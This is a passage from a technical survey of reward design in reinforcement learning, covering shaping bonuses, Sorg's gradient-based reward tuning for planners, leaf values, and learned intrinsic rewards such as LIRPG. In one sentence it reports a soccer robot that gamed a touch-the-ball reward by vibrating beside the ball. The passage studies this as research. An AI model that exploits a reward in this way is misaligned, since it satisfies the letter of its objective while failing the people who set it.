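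Count-based bonuses can cause a milder form of the same problem. Forbes and colleagues tested one in DoorKey, an eight-by-eight grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\alpha = 0.025$, waiting one step on a newly visited cell earns a second-visit bonus of 0.0125, while the delay reduces the goal's discounted value by at most 0.005, so an agent that perfectly maximised its total reward would wait.

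Shrinking the bonus to zero during training eventually removes the distortion, and Behboudian and colleagues (2020) proposed such a method in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Harutyunyan and colleagues had earlier tried converting any bonus on a single transition into a potential that also depended on the action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed this conversion can still change the optimal policy. An action-dependent potential shifts the estimates of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to undo the shift when it chooses an action.

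### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues let the agent collect its bonuses as usual and then charge it for them. If an episode has $N$ steps, numbered from 0, and the bonus at step $t$ is $F_t$, the last step replaces its own bonus with

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode. The penalty on the last step is then 3.72. Discounted to the start of the episode, this penalty is 2.71, which equals the discounted total of the three bonuses.

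At any point in the episode, later deductions will cancel the bonuses the agent has yet to receive. The only other change to its remaining return comes from deductions for earlier bonuses, which its next action cannot alter, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on actions the agent takes later. Counts and prediction errors meet this condition, but most versions of empowerment, which rewards an agent for how much its actions could influence the future, do not.

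A more general version lets the designer choose when to take back each bonus, as long as all of it is taken back and none before it is given. Taking it back on the same step cancels it entirely. Forbes and colleagues tried delays of one step, ten steps and the whole episode. They also tried "normalised" versions that first subtract the average bonus, to avoid one huge penalty at the end. The table shows their DoorKey results with $\gamma = 0.995$, giving the average episode length after training and, in brackets, how many million training steps the agent took to reach that level. Shorter episodes are better.

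| Bonus | $\alpha = 0.02$ | $\alpha = 0.025$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Failed | Failed |
| Unconverted | 60.5 (2.88) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| Repaid at the end | Failed | Failed |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 51.8 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.6 (1.17) | 37.6 (1.18) |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 37.1 (1.50) | 38.0 (1.19) |
| Repaid after 1 step | Failed | 35.7 (5.86) |
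| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 36.3 (2.62) | 37.5 (1.67) |

Most of the six converted bonuses performed much better than the unconverted one. All six have the same guarantee, but in three of their twelve runs the agent never learned to reach the goal reliably, while it did in both runs with the unconverted bonus. With the normalised bonus and repayment at the end, the agent also settled on episodes about 15 steps longer than the best. A designer still has to choose the delay by experiment.

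The conversion preserves the optimal policy, but it helps only because real agents are imperfect. An agent that understood that the bonus would later be subtracted would ignore it. Forbes and colleagues say that a long delay is useful because the agent takes longer to discover that the bonus is worthless.

Cancelling out a bonus can also happen too late to be useful, or too soon. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* instead uses the learner's own value estimates to correct the bonus at each step where it would change the ranking of actions. Bahrpeyma reports that this kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards, where the earlier conversion methods did no better than using no bonus.

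### Bonuses that reward the wrong experience

A bonus meant to encourage exploration can fail to do so even when it is the agent's only reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask what such an agent would learn if it maximised the bonus perfectly.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. If the agent chooses the display, it sees random digits and colours generated by a rule it already knows. The agent will hear the alarm if it rings, whichever option it chooses.

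Viteri and colleagues count one policy as exploring at least as well as another if its record of observations could be used to simulate what the other would have seen. An agent that inspected can simulate the display, because the rule is known. An agent that played cannot reproduce the answer it skipped, since however long the silence lasts, the alarm might still ring later. Inspection is therefore strictly better. But the bonuses favour play:

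- A count-based bonus pays for variety in the observations. For any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises it skips inspection.
- A bonus for surprising observations pays for the display's randomness, at every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- Empowerment pays for being able to change the digits.

Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better here, but some of them fail elsewhere. In a second example, an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One belief-change reward adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the sixteen possibilities. Learning all four bits at once moves the correct possibility from 1/16 to 1 and the rest to 0, which earns 1.875. Learning one bit rules out half the remaining possibilities and earns 1, so learning three in sequence earns 3, even though the agent learns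 less overall. Information gain, which measures the reduction in uncertainty, correctly gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second.

Information gain also has a weakness, because its undiscounted total can be the same for every policy. In the alarm example, that total is 2 bits over an endless life, since an agent that watches long enough will almost certainly find out whether the alarm rings. With a discount or a finite horizon, information gain favours inspection. Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total rewards every strict improvement in exploration when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability.

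Their standard is demanding because the simulation has to work in every possible world. Averaged over the agent's initial beliefs, the player's ignorance does decrease as the silence continues. The examples are also built to expose failures and assume perfect maximisation, so they do not show how often a learning agent with a task of its own would be misled. They do show a fault that taking the bonus back later would not correct. A converted count-based bonus would leave the task's optimal policy unchanged, but it would keep attracting the agent to the display while the agent was still learning.

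### An optimum the agent never reaches

Designers cannot foresee every way to exploit a bonus. Forbes and colleagues mention a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. A potential-based bonus rules out all such exploits, including those the designer did not foresee. It also partly protects imperfect agents, because they fall short of optimal by the same amount under the original and modified rewards.

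But the theorem does not limit the size of that shortfall, which is what matters for a bounded agent. Bahrpeyma finds that the theory of when shaping is safe is well developed, but that there are only partial analyses of when it speeds up learning.

Requiring a reward to keep the optimal policy can also exclude rewards that help. The planner in the five-by-five grid did better with a reward that ignored B and rewarded steps towards A. That reward changes the optimal policy. Under the original rewards, the best plan from the top right corner is to step into B for the 5, which gives a return of about 17.5. An agent that fully maximised the new reward would walk around B, which gives 14.4 under the original rewards. The planner lost nothing from this change because it started at B′ and never visited that corner.

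A good enough potential would have worked too, since for a planner it acts as an estimate of the value beyond its search depth. But the designer would need to know roughly what every state is worth. A potential is also less help to a learner with a short life. A potential that depended on hunger could not reproduce the penalty on fish that worked best in the middle range of Fish-or-Bait, because whatever it subtracted when the agent became satiated, it would add back a step later when the agent was hungry or famished again.

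For such an agent, Sorg's test is better because it selects the reward that gives the highest objective return. It would also have rejected the bicycle's bonus, because an agent that circles its starting point never reaches its goal. But the test becomes less reliable as its trials differ more from the agent's eventual lifetime. For example, trials of 20,000 steps would favour the penalty on fish, and an agent given that reward would keep eating worms even if it lived for 50,000 steps.

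## Rewards for agents that plan

A planner that finds no reward within its search depth has no reason to prefer any action, so it moves at random. A designer can add a reward that the planner can reach within that depth. Sorg tested how much this helps at different search depths, using a three-by-three grid whose rows are corridors that connect only at their left ends. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two, and the agent always sees where. The objective reward is 1 for each worm and arrives one step after the agent eats. The longest trip to a worm takes six moves, so a planner has to look eight steps ahead to find a reward from every state.

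The agent learns its model by counting the transitions it has seen. At each step, it computes the value of every action over the next $H$ steps,

$$Q^H(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} Q^{H-1}(s',b)$$

where $\hat P$ is the model's probability for the next state and $Q^0 = 0$. It then takes the action with the highest value. Sorg tried every $H$ from 0 to 9. The candidate rewards combined the reward for worms with a bonus of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action it took one step ago earns no bonus, and one it took ten steps ago earns 0.9. This "inverse-recency" bonus keeps an agent moving through the grid when the worm is out of range, until it is close enough to plan the rest of the trip.

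The bonus helped only at intermediate depths. At depth 0 the agent ignores its reward, so no reward can help it. At depths 8 and 9 it can plan a route to any worm, and the objective reward did as well as any other. In between, the best reward Sorg found raised the objective return substantially. At some depths, an agent with this reward did as well as one that looked two steps further ahead with the objective reward. With five actions, a full search tree that is two steps deeper has about 25 times as many branches.

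### Faults in the model

More search does not help a planner whose model is wrong. In a second version of the grid, the agent could search without a depth limit, but saw the worm only when standing on it. It treated each observation as the complete state, so its model predicted that a worm might be at the end of a corridor even if the agent had just looked there. With the objective reward, the agent kept returning to the same place and did worse than one that moved at random. With the inverse-recency bonus, it moved on to the other corridors.

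Two further grids each had an area that the agent's model could not represent. In the first grid, this was a dark room of two cells that looked the same to the agent. With the objective reward, the agent repeatedly entered and left on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. In the second grid, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, and the model did not capture the link between the wind's direction and the worm's position. Here Sorg's candidate rewards included a feature that tracks how badly the model has recently predicted each kind of transition. The best rewards penalised this error heavily and gave a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried, so the agent learned to take the long way round. The table shows the objective reward per step.

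| Problem | Random moves | Objective reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm out of sight | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 (remembers where it has looked) |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 (best route around the room) |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 (best route around the fan) |

In the last two rows, the reward brings the agent close to the best result it can get while avoiding the difficult area. An agent with a better model would probably walk through the dark room, but no penalty for bad predictions will teach this agent to do that.

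The reward tuned for the dark room also worked in the grid with the fan, earning 0.0782 per step, and the reward tuned for the fan earned 0.0896 per step in the dark room. Sorg calls this a small and preliminary illustration that rewards aimed at an agent's weakness can carry over to other environments. But the two grids share the same kind of fault, so this is a fairly easy test.

### A bonus for uncertainty

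Sorg chose these features by intuition, but for one kind of agent he derived the bonus from theory. This agent starts with a probability for each world it might be in and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every move. Ideally, it would plan for what it will learn along the way, but that usually takes far too much computation. Instead, it averages the possible worlds into a single model and plans as if its beliefs will never change, so its plans give no value to gathering information.

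The bonus restores some of that value. For each action, it measures how much the possible worlds disagree about what will happen:

$$\hat R(s,a) = \beta_R\, \sigma_R(s,a) + \beta_T \sqrt{\sum_{s'} \sigma^2_T(s' \mid s,a)}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the expected reward across the possible worlds, $\sigma^2_T$ is the variance of the probability of reaching $s'$, and $\beta_R$ and $\beta_T$ set the size of the bonus. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance of a pit in the next cell. The probability of falling in is then 1 in half of the possible worlds and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.25. The probability of arriving safely has the same variance, so the square root of their sum is about 0.71. If the agent knew that it had a 0.5 probability of falling in, that probability would be the same in every possible world and the bonus would be zero. The agent would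 therefore stop getting a bonus for watching a screen of random images once it had learned the odds.

Sorg proved that for suitable values of $\beta_R$ and $\beta_T$, a slightly modified version of this agent acts almost optimally, with high probability, on all but a limited number of steps. The limit depends on how quickly experience shrinks the bonus. If the agent knows its world is deterministic, one try of each action in each state is enough. If it starts knowing nothing and treats every state and action separately, the bonus shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries, much like an earlier exploration bonus that Strehl and Littman derived without Bayesian reasoning.

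The test was Hunt the Wumpus, a game set in a four-by-four cave. A monster, the wumpus, is in one cell, and each cell has a 20% chance of containing a pit. The agent smells the wumpus and feels a breeze from pits in neighbouring cells, but cannot tell which direction they are in. It has one arrow. The reward is 1 for killing the wumpus, 0 for missing it or dying, and −0.01 for every other step. The layout changes after each episode, so the agent has to reason from a few clues and cannot learn from its own death.

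The agent earned 0.508 per episode with the variance bonus and 0.266 with no bonus. It earned 0.293 and 0.291 with count-based bonuses of $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. Sorg tuned the size of each bonus separately and gave every agent the same correct starting beliefs. A large count-based bonus made the agent turn in circles, which is safe and seldom tried but reveals nothing. BOSS, an algorithm that plans as if the agent could choose which of several sampled worlds is real, earned only 0.183. It fired its arrow on the first step because it had chosen a sampled world with the wumpus straight ahead.

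The variance bonus did only about as well as the count-based bonuses in a simpler test, a chain of five states. It seems to help most when a discovery in one place changes what the agent should believe about other places. Sorg notes that the bonus sizes that work best in practice tend to be much smaller than those the theorem requires, so the designer still has to search for them.

### Learning the reward while planning

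Trying every candidate works for two or three weights but not for hundreds. Sorg's Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD) instead adjusts the weights during the agent's life. Because a planner converts rewards into behaviour by a fixed procedure, the reward weights are indirectly parameters of the policy. A solver can therefore improve them with the same mathematics that a policy-gradient agent uses to improve its preferences.

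Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = \beta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\beta$ their weights. The features may depend on the agent's history, as inverse-recency does. At each step the agent plans as before to obtain $Q^H(s,a)$. It then chooses its action at random, with probabilities

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\tau Q^H(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q^H(s,b)}}$$

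This is the softmax rule. The larger $\tau$ is, the more reliably the agent takes the action with the highest value. Always taking that action would not work here, because a tiny change in the weights would usually leave the choice unchanged and give the solver no gradient.

The solver next needs to know how each planned value would change with the weights. The answer has almost the same form as the planning equation:

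$$\nabla_\beta Q^H(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla_\beta Q^{H-1}(s', b^*)$$

where $b^*$ is the action the planner considers best in $s'$. In words, the gradient is the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes $a$ and then follows its plan. The agent can compute this total while it plans, at an extra cost proportional to the number of weights.

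After the agent takes action $a$ and receives the objective reward $r$, the solver makes two updates:

$$z \leftarrow \xi z + \tau\Bigl[\nabla_\beta Q^H(s,a) - \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, \nabla_\beta Q^H(s,b)\Bigr]$$

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \alpha\,(r z - \lambda \beta)$$

The bracket is the difference between the feature totals predicted for the chosen action and their average over all actions. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go left or right, and a feature totals 3 on the left-hand plan and 1 on the right-hand plan, so the average is 2. If the agent then receives an objective reward of 1, the weight on that feature rises by $\alpha\tau$ if it went left and falls by $\alpha\tau$ if it went right. The trace $z$ keeps a decaying record of earlier choices, so they get some credit for later rewards. With $\xi = 0.9$, a choice made five steps before a reward gets 59% of the credit that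 the latest choice gets. The term $\lambda\beta$ keeps the weights from growing without limit.

Sorg proved that PGRD converges under these conditions:

- The agent's model is fixed, and the environment and the agent's memory have finitely many states.
- The reward changes smoothly with the weights, at a bounded rate.
- For any fixed weights, the long-run behaviour of agent and environment does not depend on where they started.
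- The weights never land exactly on a point where the planned values have no gradient, which can happen when two plans tie.
- The step size $\alpha$ shrinks over time, slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite.

The weights then settle where the estimated gradient balances the term $\lambda\beta$. This point is typically near a local optimum, so a better reward may exist elsewhere. Sorg's experiments did not meet all of these conditions, because the step size was constant, $\lambda$ was zero, and in several experiments the agent was still learning its model.

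In a version of the corridor grid where moves sometimes fail and seven steps of look-ahead are enough, Sorg first gave the reward a separate weight for every state and action, 324 in all. Even with two possible values per weight, an exhaustive search would have to cover more than $10^{97}$ candidates. Starting from the objective reward, PGRD still brought planners of every depth close to the best possible return within about 5,000 steps. A reward with only four features, including inverse-recency, reached that level faster at depths 4 to 6, but at depths below 4 the return levelled off short of it. At depth 7, changing the reward brought no benefit.

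Sorg also gave the agent a wrong model with no walls between the corridors. Learning now took more than ten times as long. Planners that looked further ahead learned more slowly, and the fastest was the agent that looked only one step ahead, which ignores the model altogether. All of them still reached the best possible return in the end. This is possible because a reward with enough weights can cancel any error in the model. To make a planner with no depth limit give each action some desired score $C(s,a)$, the designer can set

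$$R(s,a) = C(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} C(s',b)$$

The planner adds back exactly what this reward subtracts, for any $\hat P$. But the reward must then encode the whole policy, and the planning contributes nothing.

When the agent could not see the worm, a separate weight for every observation and action helped little, because the right move depends on where the agent has already looked. The inverse-recency reward improved the return at every depth. The agent performed worse when it planned with the objective reward than when it did not plan.

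At depth 1, PGRD is the same as OLPOMDP, an ordinary policy-gradient method, so these experiments also test whether combining planning with policy gradient helps. It did when the model was good. In Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line, a seven-step planner with a learned reward beat both the same planner with the objective reward and the one-step version. The gradient is relatively easy to compute here because the planner keeps only its model and a record of its history between decisions, whereas a learning agent's estimates also depend on earlier rewards.

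### Rewards and leaf values

Game programs usually handle limited depth in another way. They search as far as they can and then add an estimate of how good the final position is. For a simulated run of $H$ steps that ends in state $s_H$, the planner uses the return

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma^H L(s_H)$$

where $L$ is called a leaf-evaluation heuristic, because the final states are the leaves of the search tree. A potential-based reward with $L$ as its potential gives the same return minus $L(s_0)$, since all the potentials in between cancel. That constant does not affect the choice of action, and for the planners that Sorg studied, the two methods produce identical behaviour.

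General rewards can express more than leaf values because they can distinguish between routes to the same state, which Sorg calls path dependence. For example, suppose two routes start in the same cell and end in the same cell after the same number of steps. Neither earns any objective reward, but one runs along the edge of a pit. A leaf value assigns both routes the same value because they end in the same place, whereas a general reward can penalise the steps beside the pit.

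A designed reward has no advantage over a leaf value $L$ when depth is the planner's only limit. If $L$ is the optimal value function $V^*$, it gives the exact value of everything beyond the search depth, and no reward can improve on that. UCT is also limited by how it estimates values, because it averages over simulated runs, and many of the early runs contain bad moves. If half of the runs along a narrow but safe route stray into a pit, UCT will value that route at roughly half its true worth. A leaf value cannot correct this error because it arises in the middle of the run.

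To test this, Sorg extended PGRD to UCT. The gradient for an action becomes the average discounted total of the features over all simulated runs that began with that action. This is an approximation because it ignores how changing the reward also changes which runs UCT simulates. That effect disappears as the number of runs grows. Sorg similarly extended PGRD to Sparse Sampling, a planner that tries every action at each state in its tree but samples only a few of the possible outcomes. Its sampled tree does not depend on the reward, so the convergence proof still applies.

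The first test, Marble Maze, used random five-by-five grids with eight pits that send the agent back to the start. With Sparse Sampling, learned general rewards beat learned leaf values at every depth. Even $V^*$, the ideal leaf value in theory, did worse at depth 3 than at depth 1, because a deeper tree contains more sampling errors. With UCT, in a maze where moves never fail, general rewards came close to optimal play at every depth tested, up to 15. Learned leaf values beat $V^*$ at depth 5 but were less useful at depth 15.

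The comparison is not quite fair to leaf values, because the general reward had a weight for every combination of state, action and next state, while the leaf value had only one weight per state. Sorg removed this difference in Othello, a board game with about $10^{28}$ positions, by giving both methods the same 64 features. Each feature represented one square and equaled 1 for a black piece, −1 for a white piece and 0 for an empty square. The leaf-value version rewarded the change in the weighted sum of the features after a move, and the general version rewarded the sum itself. The learning agent played black against a UCT agent that used the objective reward. Both agents searched to the same depth and simulated 100 runs per move.

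| Search depth | Result after learning |
|---|---|
| 2 | General rewards no better than leaf values |
| 16 | General rewards better than all the leaf values tested |
| 32 | No significant difference between the best of each |

Sorg expected the result at depth 2, since there is little path for the reward to depend on. The tie at depth 32 is harder to explain. Sorg suggests that 100 runs are too few for such a deep search, so errors overwhelm even a good reward. He expects the advantage to return with more runs, but did not test this. The evidence from Othello that general rewards do better than leaf values therefore comes from only one of the three depths.

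### Counting the cost

Most of these results show weak mitigation, meaning that a better reward exists, whatever it cost to find. Bratman and colleagues set a harder test, which they call strong mitigation. The agent has a fixed amount of computing time for each decision. It can spend all of it on planning with the objective reward, or spend some of it on improving the reward and plan less. Write $J_N(d)$ and $T_N(d)$ for the objective return and the time per decision of an agent that improves its reward, where $d$ stands for its search settings, and $J_C(d)$ and $T_C(d)$ for the same quantities in a conventional agent. Strong mitigation holds for a time budget $B$ if

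$$\max_{d\,:\,T_N(d) \le B} J_N(d) \;>\; \max_{d\,:\,T_C(d) \le B} J_C(d)$$

Each agent may use the best settings its resources allow. The agent on the left has what Bratman and colleagues call a nested architecture, in which a solver adjusts the reward and a planner inside the solver uses the adjusted reward to choose actions.

The solvers tested included PGRD, AtEase and one that used Q-learning to choose a reward for each state. AtEase treated the choice among 125 fixed rewards as a bandit problem, trying each for a while to see how much it earned. The table gives the approximate time per decision below which a nested agent did better.

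| Task | Planner | Nested agent ahead below |
|---|---|---|
| Small foraging grid | Full search, depths 3 to 11 | 0.22 ms |
| Larger grid with pits, correct model | UCT | 8 ms |
| Larger grid with dark rooms, wrong model | UCT | 2 ms |
| Taxi, correct model | Simulated Q-learning | 4 ms |

The thresholds in milliseconds depend on the computer, but the pattern agrees with Sorg's first experiment. With enough time, the conventional agent searches deeply enough not to need a learned reward, and it played optimally at depth 11 in the small grid. When the agents in the two larger grids had to learn their models, the nested agents performed best at every budget tested, partly because the learned rewards made them explore.

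In the taxi task, the agent has to collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination. The Q-learning solver in effect gave the planner a series of subgoals, such as reaching a particular cell. AtEase did badly because it had to choose a single reward for all states, and none of its rewards worked well in all of them. The Q-learning solver failed when the agent had to learn its model, perhaps because the planner's behaviour kept changing as the model improved.

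In Othello, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per move at the largest settings. The nested agents still won more games than conventional agents given the same time, on both six-by-six and standard boards. This is the most persuasive result because the game is large and wasn't designed to suit the method. But the conventional agents learned nothing from the 30,000 games they played. A fairer baseline might have spent the same time learning leaf values, which often worked nearly as well as learned rewards in Sorg's experiments.

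### Reusing what the solver has learned

The effort of finding a reward matters less if the agent can reuse it. In *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, Guo, Singh and Lewis (2013) studied an agent facing a series of tasks in a three-corridor grid with food and a shelter that occasionally breaks down. Each task has a different reward for eating and a different penalty for a broken shelter. The agent is a UCT planner that looks only two steps ahead, and PGRD adjusts only the weight on inverse-recency. A positive weight sends the agent out to look for food, and a negative one keeps it near the shelter.

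At the end of each task, the agent records the objective reward and the weight that PGRD had reached. For a new task, it estimates a starting weight from the weights recorded for similar earlier tasks, and PGRD then adjusts it. Over sequences of 200 tasks, this agent beat the three others in the comparison, whether tasks lasted 50, 200 or 500 steps on average. The conventional planner came last each time. Keeping the weight from the previous task worked better than starting afresh when tasks were short, since PGRD had little time to adapt, but worse when they were long.

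The agent's estimates were much too close to zero. The best weights for different tasks ranged from −1.00 to 0.90, while those it predicted after 50 tasks ranged only from −0.30 to 0.47. The predictions usually had the right sign, which was enough to help the agent. Guo and colleagues also report gains in a network-routing problem, including over a method that reuses policies instead of rewards.

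In all the work described so far, a person chose the features. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) replaced them with a neural network that reads the last four screens of an Atari game and outputs a bonus for each action. The agent adds this bonus to the change in score and plans with UCT, using the game emulator as a perfect model. The original PGRD sometimes made the network's weights diverge because its gradient estimates were too noisy. Subtracting the running average of the objective reward from each new reward reduced the noise enough for training to work.

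The bonus improved UCT's score in 18 of 25 games, and by more than a factor of ten in four of them. Computing it raised the time per decision from about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues therefore also compared it with two versions of plain UCT that were given slightly more time than this, one searching twice as deep and the other simulating twice as many runs. UCT with the bonus still outscored both in 15 of the 18 games. The table shows two of the three exceptions, Asterix and Space Invaders, along with three of the largest gains.

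| Game | Plain UCT | With learned bonus | Twice the depth | Twice the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Q\*bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 | 1,516 |

This falls short of strong mitigation, because the comparison includes the time needed to compute the bonus but not the time needed to learn it. Before the test, PGRD trained each network for up to 5,000 games or a million steps. That training would be worthwhile for an agent that plays the game many times afterwards.

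In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and can fall off the edge. The fall lasts many steps before the player loses a life, and the score does not change in the meantime, so a planner with limited search can easily miss the connection between the hop and the lost life. In one position at the edge, the trained network had learned to give a negative bonus to the hop off the pyramid and a positive bonus to all the others, so the planner could avoid the fall without simulating it to the end.

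## Computing reward gradients through a learning agent

Improving a learning agent's reward by gradient, as PGRD does for planning agents, requires computing how a change in the reward would alter what the agent learns.

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy and $\eta$ for the parameters of the guidance reward. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected objective return, and $L(\theta,\eta)$ the quantity that the agent maximises, which is usually its expected guidance return. Reward design then becomes a bilevel problem:

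$$\max_\eta \; J(\theta^*(\eta)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\eta) = \arg\max_\theta L(\theta,\eta)$$

The agent solves the inner problem and the solver works on the outer one. The difficulty is that $J$ does not contain $\eta$. The reward affects the objective return only through the policy that the agent learns, so the gradient has two factors:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta}$$

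The factor $dJ/d\theta$ is an ordinary policy gradient, which the solver can estimate from experience. The other factor is how the trained policy changes with the reward parameters. A solver could measure this by slightly changing each reward parameter in turn and retraining the agent, but a reward network with a million weights would need about a million retrainings for a single gradient.

### An example with one parameter

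Suppose an agent either eats or drinks at each step. The objective reward is 1 when it eats on the step right after drinking, and 0 otherwise. The agent has no memory and optimizes only its next reward, so it can learn only a probability $q$ of drinking. The objective return per step is $q(1-q)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $q = 1/2$.

Let the guidance reward be 1 for eating and $\eta$ for drinking. The agent also receives an entropy bonus, a common addition that rewards unpredictable behaviour. With weight $\tau$ on the bonus, the agent maximises

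$$L = (1-q) + \eta q - \tau\,[\,q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)\,]$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $q^* = 1/(1+e^{(1-\eta)/\tau})$. For $\tau = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0$, the agent drinks on 11.9% of steps and earns 0.105. The gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = (1-2q)\cdot\frac{q(1-q)}{\tau} = 0.762 \times 0.210 = 0.160$$

The gradient is positive, so the solver should raise $\eta$. The return is 0.197 at $\eta = 0.5$ and 0.25 at $\eta = 1$. At $\eta = 2$, the agent drinks 88% of the time and the return is back to 0.105. With the objective reward and the same entropy bonus, this shortsighted agent would drink about a third of the time and get a return of 0.22.

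Without the entropy bonus, there would be no useful gradient. The agent would always eat when $\eta$ is below 1 and always drink when it is above 1, and both policies have zero return. At exactly 1, every value of $q$ is equally good for the agent, so the return depends on how the agent breaks the tie. Much of the theory of bilevel reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus, or something like it, to smooth out such jumps.

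### Looking one update ahead

The cheapest approach is to ignore the end of training and follow only the agent's next update. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, did this with a method they call LIRPG. The guidance reward is the objective reward plus $\lambda r_\eta(s,a)$, where $r_\eta$ is a neural network. The agent makes a normal policy-gradient update with learning rate $\alpha$, which moves its parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. Only the learned part of the reward depends on $\eta$, so for the action taken at step $t$ the new parameters respond to the reward by

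$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The solver multiplies this by the gradient of the objective return at $\theta'$ and moves $\eta$ a small step in the resulting direction. Estimating the return gradient would normally take a new episode with the updated policy. LIRPG instead reuses the old episode and reweights each action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it than the old one.

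In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) show that this calculation changes the reward so that the policy gradient of the guidance reward points in the same direction as that of the objective reward. Their own method maximises this agreement directly, using weights on hand-picked events, such as eating an apple. In five domains, it learned faster than the alternatives they tested. They offer a proof that it solves the outer problem, but the proof covers only a single policy update, so it does not show that the final policy is the best one.

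Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games by adding it to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. It scored higher than plain A2C on all 15, and by more than ten percent on nine. It also beat A2C with a constant bonus for staying alive on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix. LIRPG and plain A2C each played for 50 million steps, and LIRPG learned its reward during those steps, so the comparison includes the experience needed to find the reward but not the tuning. The researchers tried up to 24 settings of LIRPG's extra parameters and plotted the best results, while plain A2C kept its default settings.

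The second test is fairer in this respect. It used five simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark and another standard algorithm, PPO, with no tuning for individual robots. The task was made harder by giving the agent its accumulated objective reward only every 20 steps. LIRPG did significantly better than PPO on four robots and worse on the fifth, a four-legged "ant". In a further experiment the agent trained on $r_\eta$ alone, without receiving the objective reward directly. Compared with training on both rewards, it did about as well on three robots, worse on one and better on another. The network had evidently learned much more than a bonus for staying alive, because such a bonus would not have taught the robots to move forward.

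A look-ahead of one update misses most of a reward's effect. In the eating and drinking example, let $\theta$ be the log-odds of drinking, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. After full training, the response of $\theta$ to $\eta$ is $1/\tau = 2$. For an agent that has settled at $\eta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, one update produces a response of only 0.0105, or about 0.5% of the total. Five updates produce 2.6%, and it takes about 440 to reach 90%. This hardly matters with one parameter, because the solver can take larger steps, but with many parameters it can change the direction of the gradient, because a short look-ahead gives too much weight to the parts of the reward that the agent responds to fastest.

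### Scoring a whole lifetime

A reward can also have opposite effects in the short run and the long run. In Random ABC, a grid world from the 2020 experiments of Zheng and colleagues, an episode ends when the agent reaches one of three objects, A, B or C. At the start of each life, the environment draws a value for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. These values stay fixed for 50 episodes.

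Going to C every time earns 0.25 per episode on average, or 12.5 over a life. Trying A earns 0 on average, so a solver that evaluates only one episode will discourage it. But an agent that tries A once, tries C once and then sticks with the better one earns about 0.40 in each later episode, or about 19 over its life.

Zheng and colleagues therefore changed what the solver maximises. Each life starts with a random policy, which the agent trains by policy gradient on the learned reward alone. The solver adjusts the reward to increase $G^{\text{life}}$, the objective return over the rest of the life:

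$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G^{\text{life}}_t \;\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta\theta_t\,\right]$$

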